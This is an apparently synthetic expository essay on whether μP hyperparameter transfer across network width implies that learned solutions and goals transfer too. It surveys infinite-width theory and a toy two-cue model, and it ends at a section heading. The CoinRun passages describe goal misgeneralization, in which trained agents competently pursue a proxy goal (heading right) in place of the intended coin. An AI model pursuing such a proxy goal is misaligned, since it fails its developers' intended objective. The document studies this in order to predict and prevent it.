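# Does hyperparameter transfer across model scale imply that learned goals and inductive biases transfer too?

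## Hyperparameter transfer and ambiguous training data

Hyperparameter transfer is the practice of choosing the training settings of a large neural network by tuning a small one. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps to reduce its errors on a body of examples. Hyperparameters are the settings fixed before this process starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable or causes it to fail. Finding a good value takes many trial runs, which would require too much computation for the largest models.

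Since 2022, developers have had scaling methods that keep the best learning rate for a small network close to the best one for a much larger network. Small networks might also help predict how large ones handle ambiguous training data. Data are often ambiguous in that two different rules fit them equally well and disagree only on inputs that the data leave out. Testing which rule a network learns takes much less compute on small networks than on large ones. Learning-rate transfer is some evidence that the choice of rule transfers too, because networks that trained in essentially the same way at every size would share both. But the best learning rate could also stay nearly constant across sizes for reasons that have little to do with what the network learns.

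### Why the best learning rate moves with width

A standard network passes its input through a stack of layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width, n, is the number of units in each. A unit in a hidden layer (one between input and output) multiplies the activity of each of the n units in the layer below by a weight. It then adds up the n results, and this sum causes most of the problems that come with changing the width.

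The size of a sum of n terms depends on their signs. If each term is about 1 in size and randomly positive or negative, most of them cancel and the total is typically around √n. If they mostly have the same sign, the total is around n. With 10,000 terms, the total is about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Before training, the weights are random, so the n terms in each unit's sum mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. Drawing the weights with variance proportional to 1/n makes a typical weight about 1/√n, which offsets that growth and keeps each unit's activity at a steady size. Common deep-learning software does this by default.

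Training updates do not cancel. Microsoft's plain-language account of its research on the problem attributes the difference to correlation, because updates derive from the data and random starting weights do not. In a hidden layer, the gradient for a weight (the slope of the error with respect to that weight) is proportional to the activity of the unit below it on the training example. When a similar example appears later, each weight change is multiplied by the same activity that helped produce it, so all n products tend to have the same sign. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the gradient's size. One step therefore changes a hidden unit's activity by about n × η. If η stays fixed while the network is widened from 256 to 8,192 units, each step changes that activity by about 32 times as much.

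*Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this drift in networks with two hidden layers, trained at widths from 256 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. With conventional settings, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten across these widths, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest or made its training fail. That experiment used plain gradient descent, for which the exponents differ from those of Adam, but the best rate also drifted in transformers trained with Adam. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that with conventional settings the best rate approaches zero as width grows in simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add.

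Dividing the learning rate by n in every layer does not solve the problem, because some layers do not sum over n terms. A language model's embedding layer, for instance, looks up one stored vector for each word, so its updates have the same effect at any width. If its learning rate is divided by n, a very wide model hardly learns its embeddings. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, trace most of the practical benefit of the newer scaling rules to this layer.

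### What μP changes and what it keeps constant

A parameterization is a rule for how the initial weights, the multipliers and the learning rates change as a network grows. It does not fix their values at any particular size. It says, for example, that the variance of the initial weights should halve when the width doubles. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is the one under which the features in every layer change during training by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as width increases. For a hidden layer trained with Adam it comes down to two rules:

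- initial weight variance proportional to 1/n;
- learning rate proportional to 1/n.

The first gives √n × 1/√n = 1 for the unit's activity at the start. The second gives n × 1/n = 1 for the change that one training step makes to it. Both quantities therefore stay roughly the same size at every width. Developers tune a base learning rate, and the rule converts it into an actual rate for each layer. "The same best learning rate" refers to this base rate, while the actual changes to hidden weights at each step get smaller as the network gets wider.

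The scaling rules for the other layers follow from the same reasoning about which sums grow with n. Conventional practice differs from μP mostly in choices other than the initialization of hidden weights.

| Part of the network | Initial weight variance, μP | Adam learning rate, μP | Conventional practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and embeddings | constant | constant | the same |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n | variance 1/n, rate constant |
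| Output weights | 1/n² | 1/n | variance 1/n, rate constant |

*Tensor Programs V* uses a toy example to explain why the best setting stays stable as a model grows. We add up n random numbers with mean zero, multiply the total by a constant c, and look for the c that minimizes the average value of a fixed function of the result. The total grows like √n, so the best c shrinks like 1/√n, and a value found at n = 1,000 is wrong at n = 1,000,000. If we instead write c as α/√n and search over α, the curve of average value against α settles into a fixed shape for large n. Its lowest point settles too, so the best α at the smaller n still works at the larger one. Under μP, the base learning rate corresponds to α, and the network's loss after training corresponds to the average value.

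*Tensor Programs V* also defines transfer as convergence of the best combination of settings as width goes to infinity. For the learning rate, Hayou adds that the limit must be above zero, since a network with a learning rate of zero doesn't train. Hayou proves that such a limit exists under μP for deep linear networks, and after one training step the gap from the limit shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width. But convergence alone does not make transfer useful. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) built a synthetic task on which the best learning rate at widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks, even under μP.

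The derivation of μP also makes assumptions that real training runs violate. Kalra and Barkeshli list three: few training steps relative to the width, updates that align fully with the activations they multiply, and a dataset that stays the same size as the network grows. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this alignment in language models during training and found that it matches the assumption only briefly at the start. Learning rates still transfer, so the method's success does not by itself confirm the theory that suggested it.

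### The 2022 demonstration

*Tensor Programs V* introduced μTransfer, which involves putting the large model in μP, tuning a smaller version called the proxy model, and copying the tuned settings to the large model. The largest test used the version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters (weights). Reducing its width from 4,096 to 256 produced a proxy with about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller.

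The team then ran a random search over six settings, among them the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights. It comprised 350 runs on 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and 117 runs on 16 billion. The target model trained on 300 billion. Since the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the cost of the search relative to one full training run is

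40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065,

which the paper gives as 7%. The model trained with the copied settings reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, against 2.03 for a fresh run with GPT-3's original settings, and on most tasks it performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model of twice its size.

The two runs differed in more than their hyperparameters. The fresh run used a different scheme for encoding word positions, a mistake that the team noticed only after finishing. The model with the copied settings also kept diverging until the team switched it to higher-precision arithmetic, which the fresh run did not use. Either difference may explain some of the gap. The team also did not sweep the learning rate at 6.7 billion parameters, so the test showed that the copied settings were good but not whether they were the best.

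Smaller experiments provide more of the evidence here. In sweeps on transformers up to width 8,192, the best base learning rate remained stable across widths under μP but shifted without it. On a German-to-English translation task, a full-size model and a proxy a quarter as wide received the same tuning budget. Tuning on the proxy gave a slightly better median translation score (35.33 against 35.00). Copying the proxy's settings without μP made training diverge.

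The method is now in routine use. Kosson and colleagues cite recent Falcon and Cohere models as examples. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used it to set the learning rate of a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active on any token. Training that model on 10 trillion tokens took about 98 times the computation of the proxy runs that predicted its learning rate.

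μP did only part of the work in that case. Kim and colleagues kept the depth fixed, and they handled the longer training by fitting a trend line to the best rates at shorter lengths. Both choices reflect known limits. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that μP does not directly cover transfer to larger amounts of data, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports disagreement in the literature about transfer across depth.

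*Tensor Programs V* also excludes hyperparameters that mainly regularize, such as dropout and weight decay, because their best values depend on the size of the dataset as well as the model. Regularization is conventionally thought to steer a network away from some solutions that fit the training data and towards others. If so, the original method offers no guarantee of transfer for the hyperparameters that most directly affect which of these solutions a network learns.

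### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the game so that during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied in layout, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing moves, but "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level.

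These training data are ambiguous, and adding a million more levels with the coin at the right would not help, because those levels would also fit both rules. Only levels with the coin somewhere else can distinguish the two rules. On such levels, the trained agents generally ran past the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights both do well on the training data but differ on the test data, and which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, the initial weights and the training method favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Chance enters through the random starting weights, among other things. Two networks of the same size can therefore behave differently on a level where the coin has been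 moved, so a fair comparison between sizes requires measuring how often agents learn each rule over many runs.

Width is part of the architecture and the learning rate is part of the training method, so both affect the inductive bias. Retuning or rescaling the learning rate as a network grows keeps it near the best value for reducing loss, but does not establish that the larger network's inductive bias favours the same rule.

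A shortcut is an unintended feature that predicts the right answer in training and fails elsewhere. In the modified game, the far wall is a shortcut because it reliably marks where the reward is. The term comes mostly from work on classification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes cars by the highway in the background, and points out that nothing in ordinary training prevents a model from relying on such a cue alone.

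The corresponding notion for agents is a proxy goal, an unintended objective that earns high reward because it coincides with the intended one in training. (It is unrelated to a proxy model.) For example, "go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal for "go to the coin". Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Heading right plausibly relies on simpler features, since an agent can do it without recognizing a coin.

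Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations where it departs from the intended one. An agent that gets stuck on the first obstacle of an unfamiliar level doesn't qualify, because it fails for lack of ability. Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through a level, that it pursues some reward or that it follows a fixed routine with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. In both definitions, a "goal" is an objective that fits what the agent does, whether or not the network stores one internally.

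Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions weak because most realistic tasks meet them, and they conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. It would therefore be very useful to know whether inductive bias stays the same as networks grow.

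### Five claims about two networks

Suppose a small and a large network train on the same ambiguous data. "They learn the same thing" has five possible meanings, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. Same best learning rate. A sweep at each size finds the lowest loss at about the same base rate.
2. Same aggregate loss. The two networks have the same average error over a whole dataset or, for agents, earn the same average reward.
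3. Same predictions on familiar inputs. They agree case by case on inputs like those in training. Both agents finish the same levels when the coin lies at the right.
4. Same predictions on separating inputs. They agree where the candidate rules disagree. With the coin in the middle of the level, both stop for it or both run past.
5. Same goal. One objective accounts for the behaviour of both networks across the situations they could meet, including situations that nobody has tested.

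The claims are ordered by how much information they give about the learned solution, meaning the function that a trained network computes on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They do not form a strict chain of implication. For example, two networks could reach the same loss at different best learning rates, and two agents with the same goal could act differently because only one can jump a certain gap.

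Even in ordinary use, a shared learning rate does not imply a shared loss. Under μP, wider networks generally reach a lower loss with the same settings, which is why people build them. *Tensor Programs V* notes that for transfer to be useful, the small trained network should not be close, as a function, to the large one, or there would be no point in training the large one. It describes the best settings as a coarse quantity that converges quickly with width and the learned function as a fine detail that converges much more slowly, but it does not explain the difference.

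Averages also hide differences in behavior. Two classifiers can each get 5% of a test set wrong but make their mistakes on entirely different images. Or suppose one CoinRun level in a hundred had a misplaced coin. A skilled agent that always ignored the misplaced coin would average 9.9 points per level, while one that always fetched it would average 10. That gap could easily be mistaken for noise.

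Even perfect agreement on familiar inputs does not show which rule a model has learned, because the candidate rules agree on those inputs by construction. Levels with a moved coin can distinguish some rules, but only those the levels were designed to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that runs past a coin in mid-level might be heading right or heading for the tall wall that ends every level. Distinguishing those two goals requires different tests.

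The question is which steps between these five claims are justified, and under what assumptions. Forecasting a large model's behaviour from a small one requires at least that both models make the same predictions on separating inputs. The μTransfer experiments instead measured learning rates and average performance.

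## The view that networks of every width learn nearly the same thing

The strongest case for predicting large networks from small ones rests on a mathematical limit. If the networks in a family approach one function as they get wider, any two sufficiently wide ones are close to that function and so to each other. They would then give similar answers on separating inputs as well as familiar ones. On this view, hyperparameters such as the learning rate transfer across widths because the networks learn nearly the same function.

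### A limit that covers every input

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, introduced μP and proved that it has such a limit. Fix the sequence of training examples, the loss function, the base learning rate and the number of training steps, t. Then let the width, n, grow. For every input ξ, the network's output after t steps converges with probability one to a number that does not depend on the random starting weights:

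f_t(ξ) → f̊_t(ξ) as n → ∞.

The result covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth trained by stochastic gradient descent. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the theory of infinite-width limits to general architectures and to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

"Every input" includes inputs that look nothing like the training data, which is where candidate rules differ, so the theorem supports the view that the networks learn shared solutions. Two networks could have the same loss curve by coincidence, but two networks near this limit must also give matching outputs for a strange image that neither has seen.

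The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer, where under μP the output is an average over the hidden units:

f(ξ) = (1/n) × Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢξ).

Here uᵢ is the weight into unit i, vᵢ is its rescaled outgoing weight, and φ is the fixed activation function, which each unit applies to its sum. At the start, uᵢ and vᵢ are independent with mean zero, so for large n the average is close to 0. All wide networks therefore make the same error on the first example. The first update changes each unit's weights by an amount that depends only on that unit's own weights, the example and this shared error. Afterwards the units still behave like independent draws from one distribution, which has shifted in the same way at every width. The average therefore converges again, so all wide networks also make the same second error, and the argument repeats for each later step. Deeper networks need a more careful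 argument, because the same random matrix carries signals forward and gradients back.

A small calculation shows what such a limit does with ambiguous data. Take a network of this kind that only multiplies and adds, and give it two cues, x₁ and x₂. Its one training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a correct output of 1. The rules "half of x₁" and "x₂" both fit. With squared error and a learning rate at which one step fits the example exactly, Yang and Hu's update equations give an infinitely wide network that computes

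f(x₁, x₂) = 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂.

The network mixes the two rules and gives the numerically larger cue twice the weight. On the separating input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the first rule gives 0.5, the second gives −1, and the network gives 0.2. The outputs of finite networks scatter around that value by about 1.4/√n, where n is the width. The scatter is 0.35 at width 16, so many of those networks output a negative number. At width 1,024 it is 0.04, and almost none do. In this case, a network with a thousand units is a very good guide to how one with a million behaves.

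Now suppose that both cues equal 1 in the training example. The limit becomes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is 0 on the same separating input. The outputs of finite networks still converge to 0, but at every width half are positive and half are negative. If a network's decision depends on the sign of its output, the decision never converges even though the output does. Shared limits therefore predict decisions well only when the limit is not close to a tie.

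Networks near the deterministic limit should behave almost identically when only their starting weights differ, which gives an easy check. If repeated runs on the same data in the same order disagree about a separating input, either the networks are too narrow for the limit to describe them or the limiting network scores the competing answers almost equally on that input.

Two of the theorem's conditions matter for large models. The theorem guarantees convergence at each input but does not specify how wide a network must be for its answer to a particular input to be reliable, and unusual inputs could require a much wider network. It also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as width grows. Yang and Hu defended this assumption by citing evidence that a given amount of computation is better used to train a larger model for a shorter time. But in the GPT-3 test of μTransfer,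 the target model trained for far longer than its proxies, so training length and width increased together.

Yang and Hu's theorem is for a sequence of training examples fixed in advance, so it does not by itself cover the CoinRun agents. A game-playing agent collects its own training data, and a slight difference in its early behaviour changes what it sees later. Yang and Hu expected their method to extend to reinforcement learning (training by reward) but left it out of their paper.

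### Limits in which features stay fixed

μP is not the only parameterization with an infinite-width limit. The best-known alternative is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterization, under which the activity of each hidden unit changes by only about 1/√n over any fixed number of steps. In the limit the features do not change at all. The output can still change, because a great many tiny changes add up.

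Training then follows a simple rule. After an update on example ξ_t with learning rate η, the prediction on any other input ξ becomes

f_{t+1}(ξ) = f_t(ξ) − η × K(ξ, ξ_t) × (slope of the loss at ξ_t).

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine K before training begins. If a picture of a boat on grass is more similar under K to pictures of cows on grass than to pictures of boats at sea, training does not change that.

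Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad class of parameterizations, if training is stable and changes the network's function at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a kernel, but not both. Their proof assumes that the activation function is tanh or a smooth version of ReLU. Conventional settings give a kernel limit once the learning rate is small enough to keep very wide networks stable.

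The difference is large in practice. On Word2Vec, an early method for learning numerical representations of words from text, the kernel limit left the representations of American cities and states essentially random. Networks under μP separated cities from states, and wider networks did so more cleanly. Yang and Hu also found that the infinite-width μP network did better on word analogies than both the kernel limit and finite μP networks, though the finite networks came closer to its performance as they got wider.

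Wide networks therefore do not all learn the same function from ambiguous data. As width grows, networks under μP and networks under the NTK parameterization can each converge and still resolve the same ambiguity differently. The range of usable learning rates does not distinguish the two parameterizations, because the largest stable rate stays constant with width in both. The argument that networks of different widths learn similar solutions applies within one parameterization, and it is more interesting for μP, where training on the data can change which inputs the network represents as similar.

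### Agreement at widths that people use

The infinite-width limit is of little use unless networks of realistic width come close to it. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues ran the first large test of how wide networks need to be in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They trained image and language models under μP at many widths and compared them throughout training. Since nobody can train an infinitely wide model of this kind, they used the widest network as a stand-in and checked that the gaps between successive widths kept shrinking.

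Most of their runs were close to "online" training, in which the network rarely or never sees the same example twice. The width at which networks began to agree depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Length of training | Width needed for close agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | four passes, with heavy random alteration of the images | about 512 |
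| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | one pass | about 4,000 |

Width here means the number of channels in each layer of the image models and the length of the vector that represents each token in the language models. All three figures are within the range of real systems. The largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288.

The similarity extended well beyond average loss. Vyas and colleagues tracked each network's score for the correct answer on individual held-out images and words, and these scores converged as width increased. The networks also came to represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In the language models, the attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on every other position, became nearly identical. Even the short-term ups and downs of the loss during training matched across widths on CIFAR-5m.

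These results are good evidence that the limit describes real networks, and they show that when hyperparameters transfer, networks of different widths share a good deal more than a learning rate. But the held-out inputs came from the same collections as the training data, so the experiments established agreement only on individual familiar inputs. They did not test separating inputs, where the case for agreement still rests on the theorem.

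The internal measurements help a little here, because if two networks represent the same inputs as similar and attend to the same parts of a text, it would be somewhat surprising for them to rely on entirely different cues. Differences are less surprising for cues that affect few inputs. A shortcut that matters on one input in a thousand could differ between two networks without visibly changing an average similarity score.

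### Where narrow networks fall behind

On ImageNet and in language modelling, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then gradually fell behind. Wider networks kept matching each other for longer. A width that is large enough for the first thousand steps can therefore be too small for the next hundred thousand. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results apply only when training time is held fixed. They make no claim about increasing width and training time together, which is what developers usually do with a larger budget.

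At the end of these runs, the loss at width N followed a curve of the form C × N^(−β) + D very closely. This suggests that the networks approach a limit, with loss D. The standard theory of small corrections to the limit predicts that β is 1, but β varied between tasks and was well away from 1. Researchers therefore cannot use that theory to determine how far a given small network is from the limit late in training.

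Part of the gap between narrow and wide networks comes from random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes that part. Vyas and colleagues found that this was the smaller part of the gap. On the harder tasks, a single wide network still beat a large ensemble of narrow ones, so the narrow networks had a systematic error in common.

They traced this error in a simplified model in which the features stay fixed. The target function splits into components, and the network learns each at its own speed. The squared error on a component with speed λ shrinks like e^(−2λt) after training time t. The speeds hardly changed with width, but in narrow networks the slow components made up more of the target. Suppose one component has speed 1, another has speed 0.1, and the total initial error is 1. At t = 2, the remaining error is about 0.08 if the fast component started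 with 90% of the error, and about 0.15 if it started with 80%. An analysis of image models after training on CIFAR-5m gave similar results, with nearly equal speeds across widths but a different split of the target among components.

This matters for ambiguous data because a network often keeps the first rule it learns. Once one cue has brought the training error close to zero, training puts little pressure on the network to learn another. If narrowing a network changes which parts of a task it learns slowly, it could also change which of two cues it learns first. Vyas and colleagues did not test this. Their result shows that an average over a hundred small networks can be a precise but wrong estimate of how a large one behaves, because more runs reduce only the random part of the estimate's error.

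Networks of different widths behaved less alike when they trained on repeated data. When the team trained for many passes over 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, performance on the training images did not converge at any width they tried, although test performance did. On a set of 50,000 images where half the labels were noisy, the networks differed substantially by width, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Fine-tuning on a small dataset, which often involves several passes over the same data, resembles these experiments more than it resembles a single pass over fresh text.

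### Learnable at one width, learnable at all

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) uses the theory of computation to study whether infinitely wide networks have the same inductive bias as large finite ones. It considers Bayesian learning, which involves no training steps. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and increases the probability of settings that fit the data well. The learned network is a random draw from the resulting distribution, the posterior. The networks have the same feature-learning scaling as μP, which theorists call the mean-field scaling.

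Each input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1, so there are 2^d possible inputs. A target y assigns a correct output to every one of them. Vaintrob and Hänni measure how complex a target is by how rarely a random network happens to compute it. If L is the network's mean squared error over all inputs, N is the width, and P_N is probability under the prior, the reduced entropy of y at accuracy ε is

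s(y, ε) = lim sup −(1/N) × log P_N(L ≤ ε), as N → ∞.

The chance that a random network of width N fits the target falls roughly as e^(−Ns). For a target with s = 2, that chance is about e^(−200) at width 100 and e^(−2,000) at width 1,000. Since s stays at 2 as the network grows, it measures the target's complexity independently of width.

Their main theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each d, and networks of fixed depth. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of d, the usual dividing line in computer science between feasible and infeasible. The theorem shows that four conditions are equivalent:

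- an infinitely wide network learns the targets from polynomially many random examples;
- a network of some polynomial width does so;
- some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets accurately;
- the reduced entropy of the targets is polynomial.

Infinite width therefore doesn't change what these networks can feasibly learn, but taking a kernel limit does. For example, small networks can compute parity (whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is even or odd), but kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn it.

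The proof goes in both directions between small and large networks. It gets from small to large by cloning units. A network with 10 units becomes one with 1,000 when each unit is replaced by 100 near-copies and the weights are rescaled, and the function hardly changes. The improbability per unit of finding this arrangement by chance depends only on the small network, which keeps s low. The proof gets from large to small by keeping a sample of the units. It preserves what they learned in the few directions where the data have shaped their activity, substitutes fresh random noise in all the others, and shows that the output barely changes.

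For a solution with low reduced entropy, the second construction gives a network of polynomial width whose output is within a small δ of the infinitely wide network's output on all 2^d inputs. This is a stronger result than matching average error, and Vaintrob and Hänni conclude from it that inductive bias, as well as achievable loss, is conserved across widths.

The pointwise theorem proves that a small network with the same function exists, but not that Bayesian learning at the smaller width would pick it. This distinction does no harm in the paper's setting, because the training examples are a uniform random sample of all possible inputs and the labels come from one fully specified target. Any network that learns the target accurately must agree with it on almost all inputs, so accurate networks can differ only slightly. When the data are ambiguous, very different functions can fit them,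 so the distinction could matter.

### When the data leave a choice

If we change the setting so that the first two entries of every training input are equal, and label each example with their common value, then "copy the first entry" and "copy the second entry" both fit all the data but disagree on half of all possible inputs. A tiny network can compute either rule, so both have low reduced entropy. By the theorem, networks of every sufficiently large width could learn either rule from properly varied data, but the theorem doesn't determine which one they learn from these data. Networks of different widths could therefore be able to learn the same set of targets and still choose differently between two that fit the training data equally well.

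Reduced entropy, s, suggests how a Bayesian network would choose between rules. Suppose two rules fit the data equally well and differ only in reduced entropy, which is 2.00 for the first and 2.01 for the second. The odds in favour of the first rule are e^(0.01N) to 1, where N is the width. At width 100 this is about 2.7 to 1, so more than a quarter of the networks learn the second rule. At width 1,000 it is about 22,000 to 1. Small networks therefore usually learn the same rule as large ones, but they are a poor guide to how often large ones learn the other. And since s is defined only as N goes to infinity, corrections at small widths could even reverse which rule is more likely. Polynomial bounds are far too coarse to exclude this, because they don't distinguish 2.00 from 2.01.

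If the two costs are exactly equal, even infinite width may not settle the choice. An appendix to Vaintrob and Hänni's paper describes the infinite-width posterior as a possible mixture of "vacua", a term borrowed from physics. Here a vacuum is a self-consistent solution that achieves the best available trade-off between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. Within one vacuum, the network's function is deterministic. If there are several, each draw from the posterior falls in one at random, so two infinitely wide networks with the same training data can compute different functions.

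The copying example shows how this could happen. Swapping the first two entries changes neither the data nor the prior, so if one vacuum relies mainly on the first entry, an equally good one must rely mainly on the second. Otherwise, every vacuum must treat the two entries symmetrically, as the gradient-trained network did when it gave two equal cues a weight of 0.5 each. Real proxy goals are rarely exactly symmetric with the intended goal, so perfect ties should be uncommon. Near-ties are a more realistic worry, because a small network's bias toward one goal would be least informative there.

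The random mixture is compatible with the single deterministic function in Yang and Hu's theorem because the two results describe different learners. Gradient descent on a wide μP network starts from an output of zero and follows one path, whereas Bayesian learning weighs all the solutions at once. Yang and Hu note that their deterministic limit is incompatible with a Bayesian perspective. One therefore cannot simply combine the theorems. Yang and Hu's theorem guarantees agreement on every input for gradient training of a fixed length, but gives no bound on how much width is enough. The Bayesian theorem does bound the width, but for a learner that nobody uses to train large models.

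### One mechanism for each task

Vaintrob goes further, concluding from this work that every task a network can learn may have a mechanism that does not depend on width. Informally, the idea is that each unit has a job. The task and the data determine how many different jobs there are, and a wider network has more units doing each one. In a network that computes a logical circuit, the jobs would correspond to the circuit's gates. If this view is right, studying a small network or an idealized infinite one could reveal the mechanism inside a large one.

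Modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial, provides some evidence for this view. Narrow networks trained by gradient descent and infinitely wide mean-field networks are very different learners, yet both solve it by representing numbers as rotations. But modular addition, like the targets in the theorem, has one right answer for each input. When several mechanisms solve a task equally well on the training data, each could have a version that works at every width, and that would not settle which one a network learns.

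Vaintrob does not treat the idea as established and has pointed out several ways it might fail, including specialization. The mean-field picture assumes that many interchangeable units share each job. In a network that is not very wide, one unit or a handful may do a whole job with no backup, and there is good evidence that this happens in some vision models. Such a network behaves in ways that the infinite-width theory does not describe. This complicates the use of small models as predictors, since they are the most likely to specialize in this way.

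The training method is another caveat, because real networks learn by gradient descent or Adam, which may never reach the solutions that Bayesian learning favours. Vaintrob and Hänni say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise. Vaintrob expects much of the mean-field analysis to carry over to gradient training, but allows that the dynamics, the activation function and the relative weighting of layers could make the mechanism depend on hyperparameters.

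Depth is also a problem, because the power of d in the theorem grows with the number of layers. With d = 100, going from d³ to d⁶ raises a bound on width from a million to a trillion. Vaintrob considers the bounds potentially practical for two or three layers and of only theoretical interest for deep networks, although work on removing this dependence is under way.

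## The view that a stable learning rate is a fact about optimization only

If wide networks all approach one function, their best learning rates should settle too. On this view, though, a stable learning rate does not show that networks of different sizes have learned the same thing. The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves in the directions in which training moves the weights, and two networks can match in that respect while relying on different cues.

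### Two cues and one learning rate

A model with two trainable weights is enough to show the gap. It receives two cues, s and z, and outputs

f = g·a·s + h·b·z.

Training adjusts a and b, which both start at zero. The gains g and h are constants that represent how strongly the rest of the network passes on each cue, and they may depend on the network's width. In training, both cues always equal the correct answer y, which is either 1 or −1. We can think of s as the intended cue and z as a shortcut.

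Since s = z = y and y² = 1, the squared-error loss is the same on every example:

loss = ½(ga + hb − 1)².

Let e be the error ga + hb − 1, which starts at −1. The slope of the loss is ge with respect to a and he with respect to b. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore subtracts ηge from a and ηhe from b, and the new error is

e − η(g² + h²)e = (1 − η(g² + h²)) × e.

Here g² + h² is the curvature of the loss along the line the two weights follow during training. Suppose it equals 1 at every width. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − η, so the loss after t steps is ½(1 − η)^(2t) regardless of width. The best learning rate is therefore 1 at every width, which removes the whole error in one step, and any rate above 2 makes training diverge.

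The solution can still depend on width. Training moves a in proportion to g and b in proportion to h until ga + hb = 1, so a ends at g and b ends at h. The trained model's total weights are then g² on s and h² on z.

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| g² and h² | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Best learning rate | 1 | 1 |
| Loss after t steps | ½(1 − η)^(2t) | ½(1 − η)^(2t) |
| Trained function | 0.9s + 0.1z | 0.2s + 0.8z |
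| Output at s = 1, z = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at s = 1, z = −1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The two models have the same loss at every learning rate and every step, and they agree on every training input, but they give opposite answers on the separating input. A developer who tested only the narrow model on that input would conclude that such networks follow the intended cue, and would be wrong about the wide model.

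The best learning rate can also change while the solution stays the same. If g² = 1.8 and h² = 0.2, the curvature is 2 and the best rate falls to 0.5, but the trained function is again 0.9s + 0.1z. The solution doesn't change because it depends on the direction of the vector (g, h), while the best rate depends on its length.

This example shows that a stable learning rate doesn't imply a stable solution, but not that such reversals are common, since it doesn't explain why the gains would shift with width.

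### Whether the gains would settle

A defender of the shared limit can reasonably reply that g and h cannot take arbitrary values in a real network, because they come from the network's features, which should settle under μP as width grows. Once g and h settle, so do the best learning rate and the final weights. It would also be an odd coincidence if g² fell from 0.9 to 0.2 while h² rose by exactly enough to keep the sum at 1.

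The coincidence is less odd than it looks because transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale a layer's activity to a fixed overall size. A normalization layer applied to the pair (gs, hz) would hold g² + h² constant at every width, but it would not fix how much each term contributes to that total.

The reply is right about the limit, but the gains may converge too slowly to help. Suppose that g² = 0.2 + 11.2/√n, where n is the width, and h² = 1 − g². Then g² converges to 0.2 at rate 1/√n. At width 256, g² is 0.9 and the output on the separating input is 0.8. That output changes sign near width 1,400, reaches about −0.35 at width 8,192 and approaches −0.6 in the limit. The best learning rate is exactly 1 at every width. A sweep from width 256 to 8,192, the range in *Tensor Programs V*, would show perfect learning-rate transfer while the model switched from one cue to the other.

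Because a limit exists, reversals must eventually stop as width grows, but a stable learning rate does not show that they have stopped by the proxy model's width.

### A proof that runs from the function to the rate

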